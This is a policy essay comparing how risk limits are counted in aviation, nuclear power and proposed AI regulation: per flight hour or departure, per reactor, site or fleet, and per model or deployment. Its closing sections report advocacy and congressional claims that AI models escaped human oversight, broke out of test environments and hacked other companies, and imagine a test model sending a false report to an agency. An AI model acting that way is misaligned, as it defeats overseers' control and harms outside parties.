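Besides meeting the numerical limits, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one flaw could disable both a system and its backup, the manufacturer cannot multiply their separate failure probabilities to claim a much lower one. A failure condition with a calculated probability below 10^-9 per flight hour still does not comply if service history indicates that it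 can happen.

The FAA intends the limit of 10^-9 for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as components that wear out or break at a known rate. For mistakes in design and software, it instead accepts a disciplined process of development and checking, because engineers can't exhaustively test a complex, highly integrated system. That process must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to put probabilities on crew errors.

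The good service record is therefore evidence for the whole method, including the inspections and the ban on catastrophic single failures. It doesn't show that a limit of 10^-9 would have been enough on its own, or that the same number would work for AI models. The most worrying failures in AI models are shared defects, which are closer to the software errors that aviation handles through the development process than to a worn-out pump.

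### What happened when traffic grew

The limit on system failures does not cover the causes of most airline accidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 85 fatal accidents in American commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, over 151 million flight hours. That is about 5.6 × 10^-7 per flight hour, more than 500 times the limit for one failure condition. In 58 of the 85, the pilots lost control of the aircraft, flew a working aircraft into the ground or water, or crashed while approaching or landing.

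By then, the rate for large American airlines had fallen from 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to one or fewer after jets arrived. It then stayed fairly flat for decades while traffic kept growing, a combination that leads to more crashes. Commercial flight hours rose from 8 million in 1982 to nearly 18 million in 1999.

In 1996, after the crash of TWA Flight 800, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the American rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures and called commercial aviation the safest mode of transport. It also repeated Boeing's projection that, unless the worldwide accident rate fell, an airliner would crash almost weekly by 2015. The commission called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years.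 Later that year, a second commission, requested by Congress, endorsed the goal and warned that accidents would otherwise reach a frequency "wholly unacceptable to the public".

GAO made a similar projection for the United States alone. Commercial aviation there averaged six fatal accidents a year from 1994 to 1996. GAO expected nine a year by 2007 if traffic grew as the FAA forecast and the accident rate didn't change. The rate would have had to fall by a third to keep the number at six. A fivefold cut in the rate would have brought the number below two.

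Both commissions worried about the number of crashes, but they set their goal as a rate. A rate limits the number of crashes only when combined with a forecast of traffic. The goal was deliberately far stricter than the forecast required, which left a margin in case traffic grew faster.

By 2007 the rate had fallen by about 65%, which was short of the 80% goal but much more than was needed to offset the growth in traffic. At the level of traffic GAO had assumed, a 65% fall would mean about three fatal accidents a year, half as many as in the mid-1990s and a third of the number projected. Safer Skies, the joint government and industry programme that pursued the goal, focused on six safety problems in commercial aviation that together accounted for 79% of past fatal accidents. GAO noted that even eliminating all six might only have approached the 80% goal.

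The goal may not have caused the fall in the rate. The programme built on safety work already under way, and some airlines had begun to install better equipment for avoiding collisions with the ground before the FAA required it. GAO also found that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular measure worked, and recommended tracking more frequent events that tend to precede accidents.

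### Hours, departures or a plain count

The government agencies that shared the 80% goal measured it in different units. The Department of Transportation used fatal accidents per flight hour, while the FAA, part of that department, used fatal accidents per departure. GAO recommended agreeing on one unit and preferred departures, because most commercial accidents happen during takeoff or landing. Cruising makes up most of the hours and miles but carries relatively little of the risk.

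The difference between risk per flight hour and risk per departure matters when flights get longer. An illustrative airline makes a million flights a year, with a fatal accident risk of 3 × 10^-7 per flight, all of it at takeoff and landing. If its flights last an hour and a half on average, the risk is 2 × 10^-7 per flight hour. If the airline switches to three-hour routes, the risk per flight hour halves, but the risk per departure and the average of 0.3 fatal accidents a year stay the same. The FAA's one-hour exception removes this distortion from certification.

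A rate per departure still depends on which departures count. The rate for American commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft on scheduled routes, fell from about 2 fatal accidents per million departures in 1982 to 0.3 in 1996. By 1999 it had risen thirtyfold to 9, without a matching rise in the danger of flying in small aircraft. In 1997 the FAA had moved aircraft with ten or more seats into the same category as large airliners, so the commuter figures now covered only the smallest aircraft, many of which flew in harder conditions. So few flights remained in the category that the rate was also erratic, with no fatal accidents in 1998 and five in 1999.

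For general aviation, which includes private aircraft and most other non-airline flying, Safer Skies set its goal as a count of fatal accidents, at most 350 in 2007, rather than a rate. The FAA knew the hours flown only from a voluntary survey, which it considered too unreliable for calculating an accident rate. A count doesn't require data on hours flown.

But whoever sets a target count has to decide how much growth in flying to allow for. General aviation had averaged 380 fatal accidents a year from 1996 to 1998, and GAO projected 484 for 2007 if the accident rate did not change. The goal of 350 looks demanding against that projection. The programme also set an interim goal of 379 a year for the next three years, which general aviation could have met with 7% more fatal accidents than the 354 it had in 1999. GAO asked for a more challenging interim goal, and the FAA agreed to set one.

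### Europe's rate that follows a total

SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, has a target that combines a rate with a count. It aims to reduce risk per flight hour enough that the number of fatal accidents per year does not increase, however much traffic grows. The target covers only accidents to which air traffic management contributed, such as a collision after a controller and a pilot misunderstood each other.

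The total comes first here, and the rate follows from it:

permitted risk per flight hour = starting risk per flight hour × starting flight hours ÷ current flight hours

If traffic doubles, the permitted risk per flight hour halves. With growth of 4% a year, which the FAA forecast for large American airlines in 2000, the permitted risk falls by just under 4% a year, or by about a third over ten years. Engineers still have the rate they need to judge a new radar display or landing procedure, and the public's exposure to accidents stays level as traffic grows.

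For some hazards, offsetting growth takes more than the formula implies. In a simple model of mid-air collisions, the number of collisions depends on the number of pairs of aircraft that could meet. Doubling the aircraft in the same airspace roughly quadruples the pairs, so with unchanged equipment and procedures the risk per flight hour would double. To keep the yearly number of collisions level, air traffic managers would have to make each encounter about four times safer.

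Meeting the target would also keep the yearly number of accidents from rising without showing that the number was acceptable to begin with. The target does not replace the limits in certification, because it is a performance target for a development programme rather than a condition that an aircraft must meet before it may fly.

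## Nuclear power: limits per reactor, per site and per unit of energy

Nuclear regulators usually set limits per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. For a company with a single reactor, this is close to a total limit, because the annual allowance is the same however much electricity the reactor generates. For a country, it is a rate limit like aviation's, except that the total allowance grows with the number of reactors instead of hours flown. This growth mattered less when reactors were large and no American site had more than three. Regulators have since had to ask what unit a limit should use, because some designs place eight or more small reactors side by side.

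### Core damage, releases and the people nearby

Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage a reactor's core. Large release frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactive material into the environment. Large release frequency is lower because a containment structure should hold most of the material in even if the core melts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has goals of less than 10^-4 per year for core damage and less than 10^-6 per year for a large release. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation* (2025), its staff compared a small reactor from the company NuScale with both goals.

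Core damage is too rare to measure directly, so engineers estimate its frequency through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. They then work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to overheat, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damage.

The NRC's underlying aim is to protect people who live near a plant. In 1986 it adopted two health objectives (for their history, see NRC, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, 2025). For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.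 *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, an international survey by Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), reports that regulators generally take these limits to mean 5 × 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-6 per year.

The unit of exposure in both objectives is one neighbour living near the plant for one year. If the population near the plant doubled, the expected number of deaths would also double, but the risk to each person would stay the same and the plant would still comply.

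Checking a plant against these objectives is laborious, because it requires a model of the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses for each accident. The NRC therefore mostly uses accident frequencies as stand-ins. In 1997 its staff proposed a guideline of 10^-5 per reactor-year for a large early release, one that happens before people nearby have had time to leave. They judged that this would keep the risk of prompt death within its objective. The figures fit together like this:

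10^-4 core damage accidents × 1/10 chance that containment fails = 10^-5 large early releases

10^-5 large early releases × 1/20 chance that a given neighbour dies = 5 × 10^-7 deaths

The NRC has used one in ten as an objective for containment. The one in twenty is only what the other figures imply.

The older goal of 10^-6 covers any large release, early or late. The NRC proposed it in 1986 without defining "large", and its staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that a 10^-6 goal would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives however "large" was defined. The Commission let the staff stop work on a definition, but the 10^-6 figure stayed in use.

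### One reactor or eight

In *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure* (2005), Luis Reyes, then the NRC's senior manager, told the commissioners that agency staff had always assessed risk one reactor at a time, regardless of the reactor's size or how many others shared the site. He questioned whether this still made sense for modular plants, in which up to eight small reactors might together match the output of one large one.

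The NRC's expert advisers disagreed on this question later that year. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (2005), most members favoured, on a preliminary basis, maximum frequencies for new designs of 10^-5 per year for core damage and 10^-6 per year for a large release. The designers of the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor proposed to build it in packages of eight modules. Some members would have applied each limit to the whole package, and others to each module.

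| How the limit applies | Core damage, each module | Core damage, whole plant | Large release, each module | Large release, whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the package of eight | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 1.25 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 |
| To each module | 10^-5 | up to 8 × 10^-5 | 10^-6 | up to 8 × 10^-6 |

The per-module figures in the first row divide the package's allowance equally among the modules. The plant totals in the second row assume that the modules fail independently. If every accident damaged all eight cores at once, the plant's core damage frequency would be 10^-5 under either reading.

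Members who wanted to limit the package argued that the public should be able to expect the same safety from any new plant, however its designers divide it into modules. They also doubted that analyzing one module would mean much, since a problem in one could spread to others.

Their colleagues saw core damage frequency as a test of the design. It measures how well a module keeps radioactive material inside its fuel, which does not depend on how many modules a customer buys. A small module also contains less radioactive material, and its designers might be able to keep its power so low that even the worst accident could not cause a release that counts as large.

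That argument works better for releases than for core damage. Suppose each of eight modules holds an eighth of the material in a large reactor, and the same fraction escapes in an accident. If each module and the large reactor have the same accident frequency, 10^-5 per year, the eight modules together would release as much per year, on average, as the large reactor. But the modular plant would have accidents eight times as often as the large reactor, and each one might lead to an evacuation, a long shutdown and a loss of public trust. The NRC staff's proposal, as Reyes set it out, reflected this difference. Assessors would add up the modules' core damage frequencies without regard to power, but would take power into account when adding up the consequences of releases.

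Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, objected that it was far from obvious that safer reactors needed a numerical criterion, whether per module or per package. In their view, the health objectives described a very high level of safety to aim for, and the law did not let the NRC turn them into a minimum. They also believed that nobody could yet do the calculations properly, because assessments treated fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown only crudely. They knew of no defensible analysis showing what core damage frequency would satisfy the health objectives.

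They valued risk assessment for what engineers discovered while doing it, and thought that comparing the final number with a limit added little. Better methods kept revealing unforeseen, dangerous combinations of equipment and operations, which engineers could often remove with modest effort. A limit could also do harm if it was needlessly strict and a reactor much safer than existing ones failed it.

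The majority accepted some of this, writing that risk assessment needed considerable improvement, that experience with ordinary reactors was of limited use for other types, and that digital control systems were hard to quantify. They therefore wanted several layers of protection as well as numerical limits. The NRC had declined in 1990 to adopt 10^-5 for advanced designs, and its staff were still using 10^-4 in 2025. Elsewhere, 10^-5 is common for new reactors. The survey by Gordon and colleagues lists it as a goal or limit in countries including Canada, China, Finland, Hungary and South Korea.

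### Adding up the reactors on a site

The factor of eight in the committee's dispute depends on how often one accident damages several reactors. Dennis, Modarres and Mosleh (2016), in *Framework for Assessing Integrated Site Risk of Small Modular Reactors*, define a site's core damage frequency as the frequency of at least one core damage accident per site per year. The unit of exposure is then the site-year. Take two reactors that each have a core damage frequency c, and let m be the frequency of accidents that damage both. Adding the two reactors' figures counts the double accidents twice, so

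site core damage frequency = 2c − m

In an illustrative case, each of a site's two reactors has an accident frequency (c) of 10^-5 per year, and accidents involving both have a frequency (m) of 10^-6 per year. The site's accident frequency is then 1.9 × 10^-5 per year, and adding the two reactors' frequencies gives 2 × 10^-5, which is only about 5% too high. But assuming that the reactors fail independently would put the chance of losing both in the same year at about 10^-10, which is 10,000 times too low. The sum is therefore a good estimate of how often the site will have an accident, but it can't be used to estimate how often an accident will involve both reactors.

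NRC researchers found something similar when they studied a site with two reactors, two spent fuel pools and two dry stores. Nuclear Engineering International reported on the conference session where Susan Cooper of the NRC presented the results. "Just adding" the risks of the two reactors gave no new insights. The frequency of accidents that damaged both cores was always a fraction of the frequency for one reactor, and the fraction depended on how strongly the reactors were linked.

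Dennis and colleagues sort the links between reactors into six kinds. One event, such as an earthquake, may strike several reactors. Reactors may also share physical systems, contain identical components, stand close together, or depend on the same operators or the same organisation. Identical components are the closest parallel to a shared defect in an AI model, because a design error in one module is present in all of them. The 2011 Fukushima accidents drew attention to these links, but the links remain hard to quantify. Speakers at the NRC session said that one industry database of relevant incidents held only about 100 events, and that estimates of five or more components failing together risked going far beyond the data. Links can also make reactors safer, since operators may be able to borrow a pump from the reactor next door.

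### Dividing risk by output

None of these counts includes the electricity the reactors produce. In *Basis for Regulatory Requirements for Design and Safety Analysis*, Chris Harwood, a former member of Canada's nuclear regulator, and Hatem Khouaja, a consultant, consider this a serious gap. They call criteria set per reactor-year "blind to size and number of reactors". A plant with ten modules might have a minor accident in each during its lifetime and expose the public to ten times the dose from a single large reactor with a similar output, even though every module could have met its own limit. A single small reactor may also release as much radioactive material as a large one while supplying much less electricity.

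Harwood and Khouaja would therefore set risk criteria per unit of energy, not only per reactor, and compare the results with other ways of generating electricity. The argument for this is that people will get their electricity from one source or another, so they have reason to prefer the source that does the least harm per unit of energy. The country in Slovic's coal example, which needs a certain number of tons, is in the same position.

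In figures that Harwood and Khouaja take from the researcher Hannah Ritchie, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), natural gas 2.8, hydropower 1.3, wind 0.04, nuclear 0.03 and solar 0.02. A large reactor generates roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, producing that electricity from coal would cause nearly 200 deaths a year, against about one every four years for nuclear. The figures cover deaths from accidents and air pollution but not climate change. They also average over past accidents, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe worse than any so far.

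In 1980, while the NRC was first working out its goals, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths per 10^10 kilowatt-hours (1 per terawatt-hour) and a goal of fewer than 2 (fewer than 0.2 per terawatt-hour). The upper limit matched the low end of the committee's estimate for pollution from a coal plant, which was 10 to 200 deaths for the same amount of electricity.

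A year later, an industry group called the Atomic Industrial Forum proposed a limit of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity. A plant of that size running all year at full power generates 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the limit comes to about 0.011 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is much stricter than the committee's goal, although the two did not count exactly the same deaths. Because the limit depends on capacity and not output, a plant that stood idle for half the year would keep its full allowance.

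The NRC did not adopt either number. Its 1986 policy includes a general goal that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways to generate electricity. But the policy's two numerical health objectives concern the risk to individuals living near a plant.

How a limit per unit of energy affects small reactors depends on the harm it covers. Suppose a regulator allowed a core damage frequency of 10^-5 for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity operating for a year. Eight modules of 125 megawatts would each be allowed 1.25 × 10^-6, the same as under a limit on the package. But a single module operating alone would also be allowed only 1.25 × 10^-6, although both sides of the committee's dispute would have allowed it 10^-5. If the limit covered expected deaths instead, the module might not need a lower core damage frequency than a large reactor,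 because it contains less radioactive material.

A limit per unit of output is also a rate limit, so the total risk it allows grows with output. It does little to protect people living near an expanding plant, who bear the added risk while most of the electricity goes elsewhere. For AI, the closest measure of output is compute. Whether AI's benefits could justify a limit of this kind is a separate question.

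### Sharing a site with older reactors

A person living near a plant faces the combined risk from everything on the site. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards therefore wanted the health objectives to cover all of a site's reactors, old and new. It would have barred new reactors at any site that already exceeded the objectives and let the owners of other old sites carry on as before. NRC staff would have counted only the new reactors.

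Powers and Sieber thought the committee's rule was perverse because it would allow any number of old reactors on a site, yet forbid a new and safer one beside a single old one. It also did not account for old reactors eventually closing.

At an illustrative site, two old reactors together give a neighbour a risk of prompt death of 6 × 10^-7 per year, slightly above the objective of 5 × 10^-7. A new reactor would add 10^-8. The committee's rule would forbid it, leaving the neighbour's risk at 6 × 10^-7. Replacing one of the old reactors with the new one would cut the risk to about 3.1 × 10^-7, but the owner may need the new reactor's electricity before closing the old one.

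Harwood and Khouaja see the same difficulty in any limit per site. An older plant, built to earlier standards, may already have used up the site's "risk budget". The budget also covers only radiation, so it might rule out a new reactor beside an old one but allow one beside a chemical works that endangers the neighbours more. They suggest that limits per plant would solve part of the problem if regulators carefully defined "plant".

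British regulators set some targets per site and others per facility. The targets for the risk of death to a person outside the site and for the risk of an accident that kills 100 people cover the whole site. The targets for radiation doses from accidents apply to each facility separately. This lets assessors judge a new facility on its own design while still tracking the total risk to people nearby.

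### The whole fleet

The chance of an accident somewhere in the country depends on the number of reactors, and estimates of it in the 1980s were high. The Los Angeles Times' *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a 1986 opinion article, cited safety analyses of several plants and put the chance of a core meltdown among 100 American plants within 20 years at about 45%. In 1985, an NRC commissioner said that the Commission itself put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), a critical report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

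Both figures probably go back to estimates that the NRC submitted in 1985. That August, a correspondent asked its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, to explain its core-melt probabilities. The NRC replied that even one early death was less likely than a core melt. In 1990 the NRC urged considerable caution in using averages from the 1985 estimates. The 45% is therefore best read as a rough average for a varied group of plants.

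A hundred reactors operating for 20 years make 2,000 reactor-years. If c is the chance of a core damage accident per reactor-year, the formula for repeated exposures gives the chance of at least one accident as 1 − (1 − c)^2,000, which equals 45% when c is about 3 × 10^-4. The average American reactor's risk would thus have been about three times the goal of 10^-4. The table gives the chance of at least one core damage accident in 20 years for fleets of different sizes, if accidents are independent.

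| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | 100 reactors | 400 reactors (illustrative) | 1,000 reactors (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^-4 | 45% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10^-4 | 18% | 55% | 86% |
| 10^-5 | 2% | 8% | 18% |

A hundred reactors that all just met the goal would have an 18% chance of at least one accident within 20 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 1986 policy statement, in which the Commission said it would seek reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would occur at any American plant. Reducing the chance to 1% would require an accident frequency of about 5 × 10^-6 per year at each reactor, which is 20 times lower than the goal.

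No American power reactor melted down in the 20 years after 1985. This is only weak evidence against the estimated 45% chance of an accident, because even if the estimate was right, there was a 55% chance of no accident.

Early supporters of the 10^-4 figure considered the size of the fleet. The Atomic Industrial Forum chose it so that, with the number of reactors then expected, an accident as serious as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would happen about once in several decades. With 250 reactors, the average interval would be 40 years. General Atomic associated the same figure with the projected lifetime of the entire American nuclear programme. Once the figure became a goal per reactor-year, it no longer included an assumption about fleet size. A country that built ten times as many reactors could meet the goal at each one and have ten times as many accidents.

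Reyes reported that some of the NRC's advisers thought a core damage goal should depend on the number of reactors nationwide, not the number at each site. On this view, it makes no difference to the country whether eight modules are at one site or in eight different states. But the goal for each reactor would have to become stricter as the number of reactors grew, so a designer could not know in advance what standard a reactor would have to meet.

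The fleet's average harm was much smaller than its chance of a meltdown might suggest. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cited NRC estimates that all American plants together would cause about one early death and 90 delayed deaths a year. At the time, about 100,000 Americans a year died in accidents and 500,000 died of cancer. The committee also noted that the health objectives did not cover the cost of accidents to society, which by very rough estimates would probably exceed a reasonable limit at many sites.

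### The unit in current American rules

In the United States, risk assessments for new reactors have begun to consider the whole plant as well as the individual reactor. NuScale's main risk assessment covered a single module, and NRC staff compared the results with the goals of 10^-4 and 10^-6. NuScale's engineers also assessed how trouble in one module of a six-module plant might affect the others, but they assessed earthquakes and other external events for that plant only qualitatively.

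Reactor designs not cooled by ordinary water can follow NEI 18-04, a method the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute published in 2019 and the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, in 2020. Its unit is the plant-year. The risk to an average neighbour, summed over all the accidents designers must consider, may not exceed 5 × 10^-7 per plant-year for early death or 2 × 10^-6 for fatal cancer. These are the 1986 health objectives expressed per plant. Designers also plot each type of accident on a chart of frequency against radiation dose, with a target line that sets lower frequencies for larger doses. The NRC cautions that this line is for judging safety margins and is not a regulatory limit.

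The NRC has also worked for two decades on rules that would suit any type of reactor. In 2006 it announced that it was considering them as a new Part 53 of its regulations. Gordon and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the NRC had adopted a technology-neutral approach to licensing that uses measures of harm to people. They do not specify whether the NRC counts that harm per reactor, per plant or per site.

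NEI 18-04 would give a plant with eight modules one risk allowance if the plant were defined to include all eight. Two such plants on the same site would each have their own allowance, so a neighbour could face twice the stated risk even though both plants complied.

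## Limits per model and per deployment

AI policy has mostly chosen the model as the unit of approval, much as nuclear regulators chose the reactor. This choice has practical advantages, but drafters then have to decide what counts as one model. The NRC's advisers faced a similar question with packages of eight reactor modules.

### Why approval attaches to a model

A regulator who wants to act before harm happens needs something definite to review. A model has a developer who can answer for it and a set of weights that evaluators can test. It also has a release date, and is fairly easy to stop before then. After release, nobody could individually approve the billions of queries that arrive.

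The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, has them assess risk model by model. In its fourth commitment, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company promises to set criteria for acceptable risk and judge whether a model's risks meet them before deciding whether to go on developing, selling or using the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company sets tiers of risk in advance and releases the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) applies to general-purpose models and not to AI systems, the products that companies build around them.

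Members of the US Congress proposed similar schemes in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

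The regulator's power under the SAFE AI Act to set bounds on how fast capabilities grow applies to a company's work as a whole. Otherwise, these schemes depend on decisions about particular models. Those decisions are approvals rather than risk limits, but a numerical limit would fit into the schemes most easily as a figure per model.

### The same limit for a thousand times the use

The larger illustrative developer has 4 models and a limit of 2.5 × 10^-5 per model per year. One model might answer 900 billion queries a year in a popular chatbot, while another answers 900 million for a few research laboratories. Both have the same limit, although the first answers a thousand times as many queries.

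If the regulator applies the limit to all the harm a model does in a year and keeps checking, the popular model has to be a thousand times safer per query than the less popular one. Its average risk per query can be at most 2.8 × 10^-17, compared with 2.8 × 10^-14 for the less popular one. But regulators usually approve a model only once, before release, when its usage can only be forecast.

Suppose the regulator approved a model on a forecast of 250 billion queries a year with a risk of 10^-16 each, which is exactly at the limit. If use grows a thousandfold and failures are independent, the annual risk reaches about 2.5%, but the developer may not have broken any condition of the approval.

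Growth in use matters less when the danger is a defect shared by every copy of a model, because the annual risk levels off at the probability that the defect exists. A limit per model suits that danger well, since the defect is in the weights and evaluators can look for it before release. A per-model limit is poorly suited to misuse, because a larger group of users includes more people who want to do harm.

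European law takes some account of scale. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, refers to a model's "reach" and to effects that spread "at scale across the value chain". Reach helps determine whether a model carries extra duties, but it doesn't make the model's limit stricter as use grows. The Code also commits companies to monitoring models after release and keeping their reports up to date, so a company should at least notice when use has exceeded the forecast.

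### Where one model ends and the next begins

Developers update models often, and someone has to decide when an update needs a new review. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, required a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified" model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes nearly the same trigger in another federal draft, the Great American AI Act.

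Much then depends on how "substantially" is defined. If each monthly update raises a model's risk by 5% and none counts as substantial, the risk after 12 updates is about 80% higher than the regulator approved. Comparing each update with the last approved version, rather than the previous month's, would catch the cumulative increase.

Treating every update as a new model has the opposite problem of multiplying the allowances. The illustrative developer in the table releases 12 monthly versions of each of its 4 models, and customers make 1,000 fine-tuned copies.

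| What counts as a model (all figures illustrative) | Models in the year | Total risk allowed at 2.5 × 10^-5 each | Limit per model that keeps the total at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole product line | 1 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| Each original model with its updates | 4 | 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| Every monthly version | 48 | 1.2 × 10^-3 | 2.1 × 10^-6 |
| Every version and every fine-tuned copy | 1,048 | 2.6 × 10^-2 | 9.5 × 10^-8 |

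The totals are upper bounds, because versions and copies of one model probably share most of their defects. Even so, the total allowance under the same written limit varies by a factor of about a thousand depending on how "model" is defined.

Counting time as well as models, as nuclear regulators do with reactor-years, solves part of the problem. If each monthly version is in service for one month, 48 versions add up to four model-years, and the total allowance returns to 10^-4. A developer then gains nothing by replacing its models more often. This does not help with fine-tuned copies, because they run at the same time, and a thousand copies in service all year add up to a thousand model-years.

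Fine-tuning also changes who is responsible. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, but its commitments cover only the modification. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer, would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the result. That seems fair to the original developer, who may not know what a customer did. Under a numerical limit, though, a thousand companies that fine-tuned a model would each get a full allowance, and few of them could estimate a probability as small as 2.5 × 10^-5. If they all relied on the original developer's estimate, one mistake in that estimate would make all thousand wrong.

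Many products combine several models, such as one that answers questions and another that screens the answers. Suppose the first model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a single catastrophic answer during the year, and the screening model misses one such answer in 50. The pair's risk is 2 × 10^-5, which is within the limit, but the first model alone exceeds the limit 40 times over. A regulator who accepts the lower figure is approving the pair, so the approval should not carry over to a product without the screening. The lower figure also holds only if there is just one dangerous answer. If a shared defect produced a thousand, about 20 would get past the screening model.

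Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups (2026) pointed to a wave of incidents that summer involving several AI agents. Reviewing one model at a time could miss such a danger. The Code partly addresses this by letting a company write one report for several models when the risk work on one can't be understood without the others.

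Developers have reasons to draw these boundaries in their own favour. If each model has its own numerical risk allowance, they gain by counting models separately. Two models with a risk of 2 × 10^-5 each would pass separately, but counted as one they could have a risk of up to 4 × 10^-5 and fail. If each new model brings duties such as evaluations and waiting periods, developers gain by treating a release as an update of an approved model, because an accepted update avoids those duties.

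Current policy mostly attaches duties to models, so companies are more likely to be tempted to treat several models as one than to split one into several. The Code gives them one opening to do this. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code normally requires independent outside evaluation, but a company can skip it by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The exemption spares evaluators some repeated work, but it also gives companies a reason to play down what is new in a model.

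### What counts as one deployment

A limit per deployment covers the users, tools and safeguards that a limit per model leaves out. The most careful definition of a deployment comes from work on safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first defines the AI systems, the infrastructure around them and the setting in which they will operate, then argues that they will not cause an unacceptable outcome within a stated period.

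The setting and the time window make the unit of exposure explicit. An argument about a chatbot for the public doesn't cover the same model running unattended on a bank's computers, and an argument about the next six months doesn't cover the six months after that. A developer can also include an expected number of users or queries in the setting, so that the argument, unlike a one-time approval of the model, lapses if use exceeds that number.

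The total annual risk a developer is allowed depends on the length of the window each limit covers. The illustrative developer has 20 deployments and a limit of 5 × 10^-6 for each, which adds up to 10^-4 if the window is a year. If the developer renews its safety cases every three months and the full limit applies to each three-month window, the annual total rises to 4 × 10^-4. More frequent review ought to make the developer safer, but in this case it would quadruple the allowed risk. The regulator can avoid this by scaling the limit to the length of the window.

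The boundary of a deployment is harder to define when a developer sells a model through other companies' products. Suppose one of the 20 deployments is a service through which 10,000 companies connect their own software to the model. The service has an allowance of 5 × 10^-6 if it counts as one deployment, but the combined allowance is 5 × 10^-2, or one in twenty, if each of the 10,000 products counts as a deployment.

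A workable rule might group products that have similar users, tools and safeguards, because a single safety argument could cover them all. A hundred customer-service bots would count as one deployment, and a product that lets the model operate laboratory equipment would count as another. If the 10,000 products fell into 30 groups, their combined allowance would be 1.5 × 10^-4. But this rule still doesn't account for volume, since a group gets the same allowance whether it contains ten products or ten thousand.

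The developer may also not know enough to do the grouping. Its customers choose the tools and write the instructions, and they can change both quickly. California's and New York's frontier AI laws impose obligations only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A limit per deployment would depend on information that laws like these don't require customers to provide.

### Use that never reaches the public

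Developers also run their models internally to test them, write software, and do research. In their letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They also cited models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and asked for more examination of models before any internal or external deployment.

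A limit on public deployments would not count a developer's own use of a model, even though that use can affect outsiders. For example, a model under test with a live internet connection might send a false report to a public agency. The harm might be trivial, and a handful of such incidents would be weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

Leaving out internal use could greatly understate a developer's risk. If the illustrative developer's 20 public deployments are exactly at their limits and its internal use adds another 10^-4, the true annual risk is twice the figure it reports. Internal use involves far fewer people, but it may include unreleased models, weaker safeguards and access to the developer's own code. A developer could also lower its reported risk by delaying a release and using the model more heavily in-house.

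Two American legislative proposals cover risks that arise before a model's external deployment. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before both internal and external deployment. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing and using a model, but counted only harm from a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

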